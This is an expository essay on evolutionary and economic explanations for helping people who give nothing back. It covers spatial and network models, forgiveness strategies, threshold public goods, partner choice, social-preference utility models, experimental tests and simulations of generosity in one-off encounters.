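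But staying close to home also makes relatives compete with each other. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, modelled patches that each have room for N breeding females. A helper provides a total benefit b, shared by everyone on the patch, herself included. If daughters rarely move away, neighbours are more closely related, which favours helping. But the extra daughters that result from helping compete with the helper's relatives for the same N places. Taylor proved that these two effects cancel exactly, whatever the size of the patch and however often daughters leave. Helping therefore spreads only if b/N, the helper's own share of the benefit, exceeds c, just as it would among strangers.

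Young females can upset this balance by helping each other just before they disperse, because the benefits then leave the patch with them. Taylor found that helping can spread in this case even though the helper's own share is smaller than c. Grafen and Archetti note that early studies tended to find that relatedness and local competition cancelled out, and that much of the later work has looked at more complicated settings, such as elastic environments. So helpers can benefit from staying near each other, as long as they do not compete mainly with the neighbours they help.

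Experiments give the network rule mixed support. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the decisions of 400 people who played a prisoner's dilemma on a square grid, with neighbours who either stayed fixed or changed after every interaction. They note that people in such experiments cooperate much less than the models predict. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* offers several possible reasons, including benefits that were too small relative to costs. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, found high and stable cooperation when b/c exceeded k, and a decline when it did not or when they reshuffled the players. Even the networks that sustained cooperation do not show that unconditional help benefits the helper, because players could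 respond to what their neighbours had done.

Unconditional cooperators find it harder to survive when they compete with conditional strategies. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed players using five strategies on networks. Unconditional cooperators died out when players imitated successful neighbours. They could survive when players instead considered a random alternative strategy and tended to adopt it if it would earn more against their current neighbours. Their survival depended on extortioners, who cooperate just enough to keep their own gains ahead of their partner's by a fixed percentage. Extortioners can drift into a population of defectors, and an unconditional cooperator surrounded by extortioners still makes a small profit, whereas one surrounded by defectors would do better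 to stop helping.

### Forgiving a defection

Mistakes give conditional cooperators a reason to help some partners who have just refused to help them. Generous tit for tat always helps after the partner has helped, and still helps with some fixed probability after the partner has defected. This avoids the long runs of retaliation that mistakes cause between tit for tat players.

The table shows average payoffs per round in a very long game with b at 3 and c at 1, where players do the opposite of what they intended 1 per cent of the time.

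| Chance of forgiving a defection | Earns with its own kind | Earns against a constant defector | The constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1/10 | 1.83 | −0.09 | 0.34 |
| 1/3 | 1.94 | −0.31 | 1.02 |
| 2/3 | 1.97 | −0.64 | 1.99 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 1.98 | −0.96 | 2.96 |

Occasional forgiveness recovers most of the payoff that tit for tat loses. Forgiving one defection in ten raises the payoff among players of the same kind from 1.00 to 1.83. Forgiving every defection adds only another 0.15, but it raises the constant defector's payoff almost ninefold.

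Without mistakes, the upper limit on forgiveness is 1 − c/b, or two thirds here, the same as for partner strategies. Mistakes lower the limit slightly, to about 0.66 in this example, so when forgiveness is two thirds, the constant defector earns a little more than the cooperators.

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a related strategy in games where players take turns. Forgiver answers a defection by defecting once, then tries to cooperate again whatever the partner has done since. It competed with 25 other simple strategies in games of 100 rounds, with b at 3, c at 1 and a 5 per cent error rate. Two Forgivers playing each other earned about 175 each, compared with 105 each for two tit for tat players. A constant defector earned 280 against an unconditional cooperator but 148 against Forgiver, which is less than a Forgiver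 earned against the same partner.

From random starting mixtures, 77 per cent of these populations settled into a stable cooperative mixture in which about 83 per cent of players were Forgivers. Roughly 13 per cent used strategies that cooperate unconditionally after a few moves, so some unconditional help survived among the Forgivers. When b was 2, only a third of populations reached an equilibrium that included Forgiver. Zagorsky and colleagues acknowledge that the stability depends partly on the short list of strategies.

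Forgiveness is best understood as helping now to restore a partnership that will be useful later. Suppose an injured player cannot help for ten rounds. If both players use tit for tat, they will keep refusing each other after the injury heals, because each copies the other's last refusal. A generous player would soon get cooperation going again. Generosity gains nothing from a partner who never recovers or never meant to help, but a player who cannot tell these partners from the ones who will recover has to help them all to keep the ones who will reciprocate. Once the difference becomes clear, the player has every reason to stop helping the permanent non-reciprocators.

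### Goods that need only some contributors

Mistakes and sorting do not change the donation game's payoffs. In other games, a player can gain by helping someone who does nothing. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, describe the snowdrift game, in which a snowdrift blocks two drivers coming from opposite directions. Each driver would like the other to clear it, but would rather clear it alone than stay stuck.

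Suppose getting home is worth 3 to each of two drivers, and clearing the road subtracts 1 from the driver who does it, or 0.5 from each if they share the work. If only one driver digs, the digger ends with 2 and the idle driver with 3. If both dig, they get 2.5 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. A driver with an idle partner therefore does better by digging. In a large population where drivers meet at random, diggers do better than idlers when fewer than 80 per cent of drivers dig and worse when more do, so the two types coexist with diggers at 80 per cent.

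In a similar example from Bshary and Raihani, a good worth 8 needs two contributions of 1. Further contributions add nothing, so the four players' payoffs are as follows.

| Other players who contribute | A player who contributes earns | A player who does not earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 1 | 2 |
| Three | 1 | 2 |

The two contributors earn 1 each and the two non-contributors they support earn 2 each, but this outcome is stable. A contributor who stopped would earn 0, because the good would disappear, and a non-contributor who started contributing would earn only 1.

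Nobody contributing is also stable, since a lone contributor loses 1. To reach the better outcome, players need some way to settle which two will contribute, and random grouping does not provide one. A player in a random group gains by contributing only if exactly one of the other three also contributes. Contributors gain on average only if the chance of this exceeds one half, but it never rises above four ninths, so they would die out under replicator dynamics. If the good were worth 12 instead of 8, they could persist at about 55 per cent of the population, provided they started above 16 per cent.

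Helpers are safer when one contribution is enough to benefit the whole group. Theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma. Universal refusal is unstable because a lone volunteer gains. If a single contribution costs 1 and gives every group member 2, volunteers settle at about 21 per cent of the population when groups have four members, and 40 per cent of groups have no volunteer. In groups of ten, only about 7 per cent of players volunteer, and 46 per cent of groups have no volunteer. Larger groups are less likely to produce the good, even though they contain more potential helpers.

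Raihani and Bshary give yeast as a natural example. Some cells make an enzyme that breaks down sugar, and others use the product without making the enzyme. Producers do better than non-producers when producers are rare and worse when producers are common. Defence against attack may be a human example, because each additional defender is unlikely to raise a group's chance of survival by the same amount. Raihani and Bshary concede that it is less clear which structure was typical of the situations that shaped human behaviour.

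The people who gain most from a shared good are the most likely to provide it. A fisherman who needs a harbour light every night may maintain it even though a dozen occasional sailors contribute nothing, because he would be worse off without it. The sailors' benefit is a side effect. Non-additive benefits can therefore explain why some people maintain a shared good that others neglect, but not why people make gifts whose benefit they do not share, such as money for a distant stranger.

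### Rewards from observers

Giving to a stranger may benefit the giver if the right people hear about it. Observers may reward the helper through indirect reciprocity, but they must give something up to do so. Raihani and Bshary point out that partner choice does not require this sacrifice. People who choose a generous partner expect to benefit from the partnership themselves, and being chosen may be reward enough for the helper.

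If b is 3 and c is 1, ten rounds with a reliable cooperator are worth 20. Helping once then gives the helper a net gain if it raises the chance of such a partnership by more than five percentage points, whatever the recipient does afterwards. Bshary and Raihani think partner choice has better support outside the laboratory than indirect reciprocity. One of their examples is the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, known as its clients. Cleaners prefer to bite off the clients' mucus, which the clients dislike. Clients with several cleaners to choose from leave one that bites. New arrivals watch how a cleaner treats its current client before they approach, and cleaners bite less when other fish are watching.

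The biologist Gilbert Roberts and the psychologist Pat Barclay have developed the idea of competitive altruism, in which individuals try to be more generous than their rivals to attract better partners. They compete because partners have limited time and resources. *Runaway Competition*, which extends a model of competitive helping, explains that the attention and help one individual receives leave less for everyone else. An otherwise adequate level of generosity may therefore fail to attract a partner if somebody else gives more. This could explain why people sometimes give far more than they could expect the recipient to return.

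Generosity can also signal other qualities. Herbert Gintis, Eric Alden Smith and Samuel Bowles argued in 2001 that providing a benefit to a whole group can be an honest signal of someone's value as a mate or ally. Suppose a public gift takes 1 unit of effort from a capable person and 4 from a less capable person, and observers offer anyone who gives an alliance worth 3 units of effort. Capable people gain 2 units by giving, while others would lose 1, so only capable people give and observers can rely on the signal.

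This condition does not include the benefit to recipients, so the signal works even if all of them are free riders. But a display that helps nobody would work just as well if its costs differed in the same way. Signalling theory is therefore better at explaining why people might make visible sacrifices than why those sacrifices help others. One explanation is that groups do better when their members compete through useful gifts rather than waste.

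Experiments show that partner choice can sustain cooperation. In Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, participants dropped defectors, formed links with cooperators, and kept cooperation high when they could change their connections often. Cooperation failed when they had few chances to do so. Cooperators profited because other people preferred them and because they could leave, not because they stayed with defectors.

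Partner choice also gives people a reason to help strangers with no known record of cooperating, because helping first can reveal whether a stranger will cooperate. This benefits the helper if cooperative partners are common enough and the gains from finding one outweigh the losses from helping those who give nothing back. Raihani and Bshary add that people can keep these losses small by starting with minor favours, such as holding a door open, and helping more as the relationship develops. People can also divide a single exchange into steps and stop if the other side does not reciprocate, so a permanent non-reciprocator receives only the first small favour.

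Observers can reward only help they know about, and Raihani and Bshary report that people cooperate more in public than in anonymous games. Pictures of eyes have also increased prosocial behaviour in some experiments, but other researchers failed to replicate the effect. Observers must also approve of the help. Under stern judging, a donor who helps a defector gets a bad reputation, and very generous people sometimes attract hostility. Helping someone who clearly cannot repay is probably safer for the helper's reputation than helping a known free rider. Neither recipient gives anything back, but a helper who gains a valuable partner as a result has made no lifetime sacrifice in the biological sense.

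### A stake in the other's survival

Helping may benefit the helper even when nobody observes it, if the helper depends on the recipient. A herd animal is safer from predators in a larger herd, so it benefits from the presence of others that have never helped it. If a helper gains s for every unit the recipient gains, giving the recipient b at a loss of c benefits the helper overall when sb exceeds c. Raihani and Bshary attribute this version of Hamilton's rule, in which interdependence replaces relatedness, to Roberts.

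Suppose s is one half, b is 3 and c is 1. A helper gives up 1 and gains 1.5 through the recipient's improved condition, whether or not the recipient ever helps. A game that is a prisoner's dilemma when payoffs are measured in food or money is then not one when they are measured in fitness. Bshary and Raihani warn that experimenters who look only at immediate payoffs may misread what the players gain. They cite zebra finches, which raise their young in pairs. In a repeated game with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the birds failed to cooperate with strangers but cooperated almost unconditionally with their partners.

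A stake in someone's survival can be hard to distinguish from ordinary reciprocity. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes large reef fish that wait for a cleaner to leave their mouths before fleeing a predator. Trivers explained this as reciprocal altruism, because the large fish will need the same cleaner again. But the large fish gains from the cleaner's survival even if the cleaner doesn't treat it any better for having waited, because the cleaner will go on eating parasites for its own benefit.

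A helper's stake in each other person tends to shrink as the group grows. If its fortunes depend equally on n other people, its stake in any one of them may be only about 1/n. When b is three times c, helping one of them would then leave the helper better off only if n were below three. Ohtsuki and colleagues describe their network rule in similar terms: "The fewer friends I have the more strongly my fate is bound to theirs." If several people depend on the same person, they also face a volunteer's dilemma, because each would prefer that someone else help.

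A helper's stake in a recipient also depends on how hard the recipient would be to replace. People who can easily find new partners lose little when an old one falls ill. The freedom to choose partners makes a generous reputation valuable, but it can also weaken the reason to look after a particular partner. Interdependence better explains care within small, stable groups, including care for sick members who cannot help at the time. It explains care for a permanently disabled member only if the others would be worse off without that person.

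Competition between groups could give people a stake in the welfare of their whole group, since everyone in it may suffer if it loses a war. Bshary and Raihani regard it as an open question whether humans are, or were, much more interdependent than other species. Raihani and Bshary observe that even if humans were, competition between groups would favour helping fellow members and possibly harming outsiders. Yet many participants in anonymous experiments help the other players, despite having no particular reason to think that those players belong to their own group.

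## The view that people value helping for its own sake

People who help anonymous strangers in experiments may simply care what happens to them. Economists include such concerns in a person's utility function. A selfish player's utility in a laboratory game is the money they earn, and models of social preferences add terms for what other people earn, for the act of giving, or for how others have behaved.

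The models' predictions differ most for situations where nobody else contributes, as the four-player public goods game shows. A player who contributes a token gets 0.4 tokens back and so loses 0.6, while the other three players gain 1.2 in total.

### Caring about what others receive

In the simplest model, pure altruism, a player's utility is

own payoff + a × (sum of the other players' payoffs).

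The prosocial weight a is how much the player values a token that goes to someone else, relative to one of their own. Contributing a token changes the player's utility by 1.2a − 0.6, which is positive if a is above one half, whatever the others do. A player with a weight of 0.6 therefore contributes all 20 tokens even when the other three contribute nothing, and ends with 8 tokens while they have 28 each. If the weight is 0.4, the player contributes nothing, even when the other three contribute everything.

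A constant weight is a simplification, because people may care less about each further gain as others receive more. Croson's *Theories of Commitment, Altruism and Reciprocity* uses a version of altruism with diminishing returns, in which people give less when others give more. Suppose a player's utility is 0.7 times the logarithm of their own payoff plus 0.3 times the logarithm of everything the pool pays out. This player contributes the most, 10 tokens, when everyone else free rides by contributing nothing. They contribute 5 if the others contribute 10 between them, and none once the others' total reaches 20.

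Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, added a private reward for giving, known as warm glow. If warm glow is the only social motive, utility is

own payoff + g × (own contribution).

The player contributes if g exceeds 0.6, whatever the others do and however little they gain from the token. Andreoni's own model, impure altruism, combines warm glow with concern for the total supply of the good. Pure altruists care only that the good exists, so a government grant of one dollar to a charity should displace a dollar of private donations. Donors who enjoy a warm glow get it only from their own gifts, so they would cut back by less. Croson notes that studies of actual donations find little of the displacement that pure altruism implies.

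### Caring about fairness

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that people dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones behind. Utility in their model is

own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

If the other three players contribute nothing, each token a player gives puts that player one token further behind each of them and lowers the player's utility by 0.6 + α, so the player gives nothing. If the other three contribute everything, a player who holds back is ahead of them, and each token given narrows that lead by one. The player then contributes if β exceeds 0.6.

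People who are averse to inequity can still help some of those who give nothing back. If someone with 20 tokens gives up 1 so that a person who has none and cannot help in return receives 3, the gap between them narrows by 4, and the giver gains utility if β is above one quarter. The same giver can refuse to help a free rider who is equally well off.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, combined self-interest with concern for efficiency and for the worst off:

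(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff].

A player who cares only about the total (δ = 0) contributes whenever λ is above one half. Concern for the worst off changes this when others free ride, because the lone contributor is the worst off. Each token contributed raises the total by 0.6 and lowers the lowest payoff by 0.6. If δ is one half, these effects cancel, leaving only the player's own loss. If everyone else contributes fully, each token raises both the total and the lowest payoff, and a player with the same δ contributes if λ is above about 0.55.

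In these models, it matters who is ahead but not why. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, made utility depend on how people treat each other. In his two-player model, it is

own payoff + (partner's kindness) × (1 + own kindness).

Kindness measures what someone gives the other player against the midpoint of what they could have given. In the donation game, helping scores one half and refusing scores minus one half. Returning a partner's help adds one half to the second term, which outweighs a cost c below one half. Helping a defector subtracts one half from that term, and the helper also loses c. A partner who is unable to help has made no choice and scores zero, so reciprocity gives no reason to help them either. In groups, the same reasoning favours withholding contributions from free riders.

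### Following a moral rule

People may also contribute because they think they should do what they would want everyone to do. Croson traces this idea in economics to Laffont and Harsanyi, and calls such theories commitment theories. If all four players give x tokens, each ends with 20 + 0.6x. Someone who follows this rule therefore gives all 20, even if they know that the others will give nothing. They need not particularly care about the others' payoffs.

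An altruist and someone following a moral rule can act differently when a good has a threshold. In the earlier example of a good that needs two contributors, a third contribution helps nobody, so an altruist would keep the money. Someone following the rule would still pay, because they ask only whether it would be better if everyone contributed or if nobody did.

Moral rules can have conditions too. Under Robert Sugden's rule, people must give as much as the least generous other member of the group, up to the amount they would want everyone to give. If one member gives nothing, the others have no obligation to give.

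The table shows when each motive leads a player to contribute in the four-player game.

| Motive | If the other three give nothing | If the other three give everything |
|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism, constant weight | If a is above 0.5 | If a is above 0.5 |
| Warm glow | If g is above 0.6 | If g is above 0.6 |
| Inequity aversion | Never | If β is above 0.6 |
| Efficiency and the worst off, weighted equally | Never | If λ is above about 0.55 |
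| Reciprocity | Never | If the cost is small enough |
| Unconditional moral rule | Always | Always |

### Testing altruism against warm glow

A contribution to a group of free riders could come from altruism, warm glow, a moral rule or a mistake. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, points out that selfish players in the usual public goods game should give nothing, so they can err only by giving too much, which looks like generosity.

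Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, avoided this problem by randomly changing the value of a kept token before each decision, from 1 to 20 points. A contributed token gave each of four group members a fixed number of points. When a kept token was worth less than the player's own return from contributing it, even a selfish player should have contributed. Players failed to do so in 4 per cent of those cases, which gives an idea of how often they made mistakes. The single rule that best fitted all the decisions was to contribute when a kept token was worth no more than 1.1 times the contributor's own return. In the four-player game described above, a kept token is worth 2.5 times that return, so a typical participant would have needed a much stronger taste for giving to contribute there.

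In *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (1997), Palfrey and Prisbrey reported that warm glow was small on average and varied between people. They found no significant altruism.

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, reached the opposite conclusion about the motive. They asked 32 students to divide 25 tokens in each of ten games, with no feedback between games, and varied the giver's cost separately from the others' gain. In pairs where each token given cost the giver one cent, average contributions rose from 6.7 to 14.5 tokens as the partner's gain rose from 2 to 12 cents. Warm glow alone cannot explain this increase, because the giver's cost and the act of giving stayed the same.

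Altruism was still weak, with an average weight of 0.10, meaning that the average participant would give up at most ten cents to give someone else a dollar. The highest individual estimate was 0.45. One of the ten games had the same proportions as the four-player game here, where a pure altruist needs a weight above one half to contribute, yet participants gave an average of 4.9 of their 25 tokens. In Goeree and colleagues' model, these contributions must count as noise, which includes mistakes and any motives the model omits. The two experiments' results differ on whether people care about the benefit to others, but in both, the average concern is too weak to justify contributing in the four-player game.

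### Do people respond to what others give?

Croson tested theories of altruism, moral rules and reciprocity by examining whether people give more or less when they expect others to give. In her first experiment, 24 students played repeated public goods games in groups of four. Before each round, they guessed how much the other three would contribute, and they earned money for accurate guesses. For 22 of the 24, higher guesses went with higher contributions. On average, students contributed an extra fifth of a token for each extra token they expected from the other three combined. Results were similar in a version without guesses and in one where the groups changed after every round.

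Croson concluded that the evidence favours reciprocity over altruism and unconditional commitment. Her test was likely to miss commitment, because she sorted individuals by whether the correlation between their guesses about others' contributions and their own contributions was positive, negative or exactly zero. Someone who aimed at a fixed contribution but sometimes departed from it would almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. Gächter adds that people may project their own intentions onto others, so that generous people expect generosity. If so, the correlation does not show that the guesses caused the contributions.

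A positive correlation does not rule out altruism either. Croson's altruists care about what the pool produces, but an altruist might instead care about what the others end up with, as in one of Goeree and colleagues' models. Each token contributed by one of the other three makes the altruist 0.4 richer but the three only 0.2 richer in total, because the contributor gave up the token. Suppose an altruist gives equal weight to the logarithms of their own payoff and of the others' combined payoff. This altruist contributes nothing if the others give nothing and about 7 tokens if they give everything, so an observer would probably take them for a conditional cooperator.

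In Croson's last experiment, people matched the median contribution of the other group members rather than the lowest, which counts against Sugden's rule. If two of the other three players give 20 tokens and the third gives none, the median is 20, so someone who is only trying to do what others do will keep contributing, and the free rider will benefit.

### Conditional cooperation without reciprocity

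Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Both Fehr and Schmidt's model and Charness and Rabin's model predict that the second player will answer cooperation with cooperation if the weight on the first player's payoff exceeds

gain from defecting ÷ (gain from defecting + loss to the first player).

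Both models also predict that the second player will answer defection with defection.

Baader and colleagues had online workers and students play eight such games with different payoffs. When defecting would gain the second player 100 points and take 460 from the first, the threshold was 0.18, and 48 per cent of each group cooperated only if the first player did. When defecting would gain the second player 300 points and take 320 from the first, the threshold was 0.48, and the share who did this fell to 27 per cent of workers and 32 per cent of students. More than 70 per cent of participants changed strategy at least once across the eight games. If people refused to exploit cooperators on principle, their choices should not depend on the payoffs in this way.

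Selfish players who make more mistakes when mistakes reduce their payoff only slightly could produce a similar pattern. Baader and colleagues therefore had other students play 64 games and estimated each person's concern for others separately from random mistakes. Second players, who always earned at least as much as their partners, put an average weight of 0.41 on their partner's payoff and 0.59 on their own. First players, who could earn less than their partners, put an average weight of −0.11 on their partner's payoff. The estimates for first players may partly reflect dislike of risk, since only they could lose by trusting someone.

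These results suggest that people may withhold help from free riders because free riders are ahead, not because they behaved badly. If a free rider is poor, concern for those who are behind gives people a reason to help, while reciprocity gives them a reason to refuse.

Baader and colleagues found little sign of reciprocity. If second players were repaying kindness, they should have cared more about a first player who gave up more by cooperating. Only 4 of the 68 people the study could test showed this difference. But second players decided only how to respond to cooperation, so the study could not detect a wish to punish defectors, which other experiments have found to be stronger than the wish to reward kindness. When Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed two classic public goods experiments in *Motives for Giving*, they also found more support for inequality aversion than for reciprocity,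 altruism or warm glow.

### Altruism in repeated games

Social preferences seem to matter less when people can gain by cooperating. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which chance sometimes reversed a player's move. The same people then played a dictator game, in which they divided six dollars between themselves and a stranger who had no say. The benefit of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemmas was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost. At 1.5, always defecting was the only equilibrium, but at the higher ratios cooperation could be sustained.

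At the lowest ratio, people who gave money to the stranger cooperated about 16 percentage points more often overall. At the higher ratios, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The first result comes from only three sessions, and the link between giving and first-round cooperation alone was not significant without further controls. Still, the pattern suggests that altruism matters mainly where helping does not benefit the helper. Most participants also said that earning points in the long run mattered more to them than helping the other player.

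Dreber and colleagues then asked whether social preferences could explain the strategies people chose. With Fehr and Schmidt's favoured parameters (α = 2, β = 0.6), "always cooperate" gave less utility than any of the ten other strategies at all four benefit-to-cost ratios, because unconditional cooperators fall far behind when they meet defectors. Simple altruism with a weight of 0.22 fitted behaviour fairly well at the lowest ratio. But when the benefit was four times the cost, simple altruism favoured always cooperating or retaliating only after three defections in a row, and few participants did either.

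Patience with a partner who defects is poor evidence of altruism. In these games, strategies that overlooked a first defection earned well when cooperation was valuable, and people who gave to the stranger were no more likely than others to use them.

### Strong reciprocity

Some researchers attribute human cooperation to strong reciprocity, a willingness to reward cooperators and punish defectors even when neither brings any future gain. It explains behaviour that self-interest cannot, such as returning a favour to a stranger one will never meet again. Unlike altruism, it also explains why people give up part of their own payoff to punish free riders. An altruist who puts any positive weight on a free rider's payoff would lose from both the sacrifice and the harm to the free rider.

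But strong reciprocity predicts hostility towards free riders, so it can lead people to help them only indirectly. Strong reciprocators may cooperate before they know what others will do, or contribute to a shared pool because most members do, even though one does not. The theory predicts that they will stop helping someone when they know that person has refused to help and they can direct their help elsewhere.

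Evidence that people sacrifice money to reward and punish therefore does little to explain why some people keep supporting free riders. Both kinds of behaviour cost money, but the first punishes free riders while the second helps them. Steady support requires a motive that persists when others refuse to reciprocate, such as strong altruism, warm glow or an unconditional moral rule.

### Steady contributors and fair exchange

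Steady contributors also pose a problem for theories that ground morality in fair exchange. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber defended one such theory in *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), arguing that the moral sense evolved through partner choice. People who took more than their share lost partners, while those who accepted too little did worse than they could have with other partners. Selection therefore favoured a sincere concern for sharing costs and benefits fairly.

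Gill, Packer and Van Bavel (2013), in *More to morality than mutualism*, replied that some people in economic experiments always contribute to the collective good, and that mutualistic motives can hardly explain this. They added that such people can prompt others to behave in apparently altruistic ways. They accepted that mutualism probably explains much moral action but denied that it explains all of it.

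Steady contributors do seem to give more than fair exchange calls for. A lone contributor ends up far poorer than the free riders, and no ordinary principle of fair division would recommend that outcome for people who started out equal. This objection to mutualism is weaker as an argument about evolution. Partner choice might favour people who are sometimes too generous if their reputation attracts good partners elsewhere, and a moral sense that evolved for fair exchange could lead people to give too much in an anonymous laboratory. Steady giving also does not identify a motive by itself. The strongest evidence against mutualism would come from people who keep contributing when they understand the game, know that others are exploiting them and expect no one to find out.

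### Does a utility function explain anything?

Critics often object that utility functions only redescribe behaviour. If someone helps a free rider, an economist can always add a term for helping free riders and conclude that the person maximised utility. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2025) mention the criticism that utility theory risks becoming a tautology if utility can include any possible motive.

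The objection holds when someone adds a term after the fact to fit a single choice, but it is weaker when the same formula has to fit many choices. A person with a constant altruistic weight of 0.3 must contribute when losing 1 brings others 4, and must refuse when it brings them 2. Someone who does the reverse does not fit the model, however generous they are. Warm glow comes closest to redescribing the behaviour, since it explains giving by a taste for giving. But it implies that people ignore how much good a gift does, whereas Goeree and colleagues' participants took this into account.

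In Baader and colleagues' second study, a model with social preferences correctly classified 89 per cent of choices by the players it could be fitted to, compared with 80 per cent for a model with selfish preferences and noise. This is only moderately strong evidence, because they used the same choices to estimate the weights. Goeree and colleagues ran a harder test by applying their estimates to 12 new participants, some of whose games had groups as large as 12. The model with diminishing concern for others predicted average contributions well, but the one with a constant weight overestimated the effect of the largest groups. Dreber and colleagues' results are another such failure, and these failures show that the models are not tautologies, since a tautology could not fail.

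Even a successful formula does not explain where the preferences come from. In a model by Princepe and colleagues, people come to care more about others whenever caring makes them happier. When applied to a prisoner's dilemma, the model has a stable outcome in which one player keeps helping and the other never does, because the helper's happiness comes entirely from the other player's happiness. But the model assumes that people pursue happiness rather than material success, so it does not explain how such helpers would survive competition with people who take more and give less.

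A weight on other people's payoffs, fitted to a person's choices, cannot establish that the person values helping. Someone who contributes 10 tokens in every round might enjoy giving or follow a moral rule, but might also be repeating what usually works outside the laboratory.

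## The view that it is a habit carried over from repeated encounters

Most people deal mainly with others they will meet again, often in front of witnesses, so refusing to help can end a valuable relationship or damage their reputation. Evolution or experience may therefore have given people a disposition to help that persists even when they can gain nothing in return. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of tipping a waiter in a foreign restaurant that the traveller will never revisit. Many travellers leave a tip even though no law requires it, nobody they know is watching, and the waiter will have no chance to return the favour.

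This view is compatible with a sincere wish to help, since the habit may work by producing that wish. It also explains where the wish comes from, which a utility function does not.

The simplest version is evolutionary mismatch, also known as the "big mistake" hypothesis. On this view, human psychology evolved in small groups of relatives and long-term partners, where no encounter was one-off or anonymous, so people now treat strangers as if they will meet them again. Raihani and Bshary compare this with two better-known mismatches. People readily develop phobias of snakes and spiders but not of cars, and they eat too much of the sugar, fat and salt that used to be scarce. Critics reply that hunter-gatherers also traded and feuded with outsiders, so they probably had some one-off encounters.

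### The cheaper mistake

A second version accepts that one-off encounters occurred and assumes only that people could not be sure which ones they were. Someone who meets a stranger can then make two mistakes: helping a person they will never see again, or refusing to help a future partner. According to error management theory, if one mistake is much more harmful than the other, selection favours making the less harmful one more often.

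Suppose b is 3, c is 1 and the stranger plays tit for tat. Helping loses 1 now. If the two meet again, they can expect nine more rounds of mutual help, each worth 2, and refusing now would forfeit all 18. If the chance of meeting again is p, helping changes the expected payoff by 18p − 1. This is positive if p exceeds 1 in 18, or about 5.6 per cent, so someone who is 90 per cent sure of never seeing the stranger again should still help.

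This assumes that the stranger will reciprocate. If only a share q of strangers do, helping leaves the helper better off on average when pq exceeds 1/18, where p is the chance of meeting again. That chance must be above 1 in 9 if half of strangers reciprocate, and above 5 in 9 if one in ten does. If the stranger is certain not to reciprocate, q is zero and helping never leaves the helper better off.

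Raihani and Bshary apply the same reasoning to being watched. If being seen to refuse harms someone much more than a wasted favour does, helping can be the better choice even when an observer is unlikely.

### Simulating the evolution of one-off help

*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) tested whether selection would produce this behaviour in simulated populations of 500 agents. In every generation, the program paired the agents at random and gave each pair either a single round of the donation game or a repeated game.

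The agents did not know whether their game was one-off or repeated. Each saw a number that stood for all the clues a real person might have, such as a stranger's accent or the distance from home. Numbers tended to be higher in repeated games, but the ranges overlapped. Agents combined this clue with accurate knowledge of how common one-off games were, and concluded that they were in whichever kind of game was more likely. They then either played tit for tat or defected throughout. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring on average, and 5 per cent of offspring had a small mutation.

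Two traits could evolve over 10,000 generations: the probability of cooperating after concluding that the game was one-off, and the probability of cooperating after concluding that it was repeated. The first began near 0 and the second near 1, the optimal values under standard theory. Delton and colleagues varied the share of one-off games from 10 to 90 per cent, the average length of repeated games from 2 to 100 rounds, and the benefit of help from 1.5 to 10 times its cost. They also used three degrees of overlap between the clues, and ran each of the 750 combinations four times.

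The table shows three cases in which b was 3, c was 1 and half of the games were one-off. The third column gives the break-even chance from the calculation above, assuming the partner cooperates.

| Average length of repeated games | Chance that a "one-off" game is really repeated | Chance at which helping breaks even | Agents who think the game is one-off cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 12.5% | 87% of the time |
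| 10 rounds | 16% | 5.6% | 96% of the time |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 5.6% | 47% of the time |

In the last case the chance of a repeated game is only just above the break-even point, so selection for helping is weak.

In a second set of 3,000 runs, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before treating a game as repeated could evolve. With similar settings, they ended up cooperating in about 60 per cent of one-off games and defecting in 1 per cent of repeated ones. The results were similar, though weaker, when agents sometimes defected by accident and never forgave a defection. Cooperation in one-off games mostly failed to evolve where repeated games were too short, or help too inefficient, for cooperation to benefit agents even in repeated games.

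Most participants in experiments say they believe the experimenter's assurance that they will not meet again. Even if they are sincere, this does not refute the theory. The agents in the first set of runs also concluded, by ideal reasoning, that they would not meet again, and they still usually cooperated because selection had shaped their motives separately from their beliefs.

### Partners who forgive a bad start

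Simulated agents who defected did so for the whole game, so they could not repair a bad start. McNally and Tanner objected that more flexible agents would have less reason to help at first. In the earlier example, suppose someone refuses to help a stranger but starts cooperating if they meet again. A tit for tat partner retaliates once, so the person loses 1 in the second round and gains 2 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 15 over those nine rounds instead of 18. Because the initial refusal loses them only 3, helping at first is better only if the chance of meeting again exceeds one third. If the partner overlooks a first refusal, refusing is always better.

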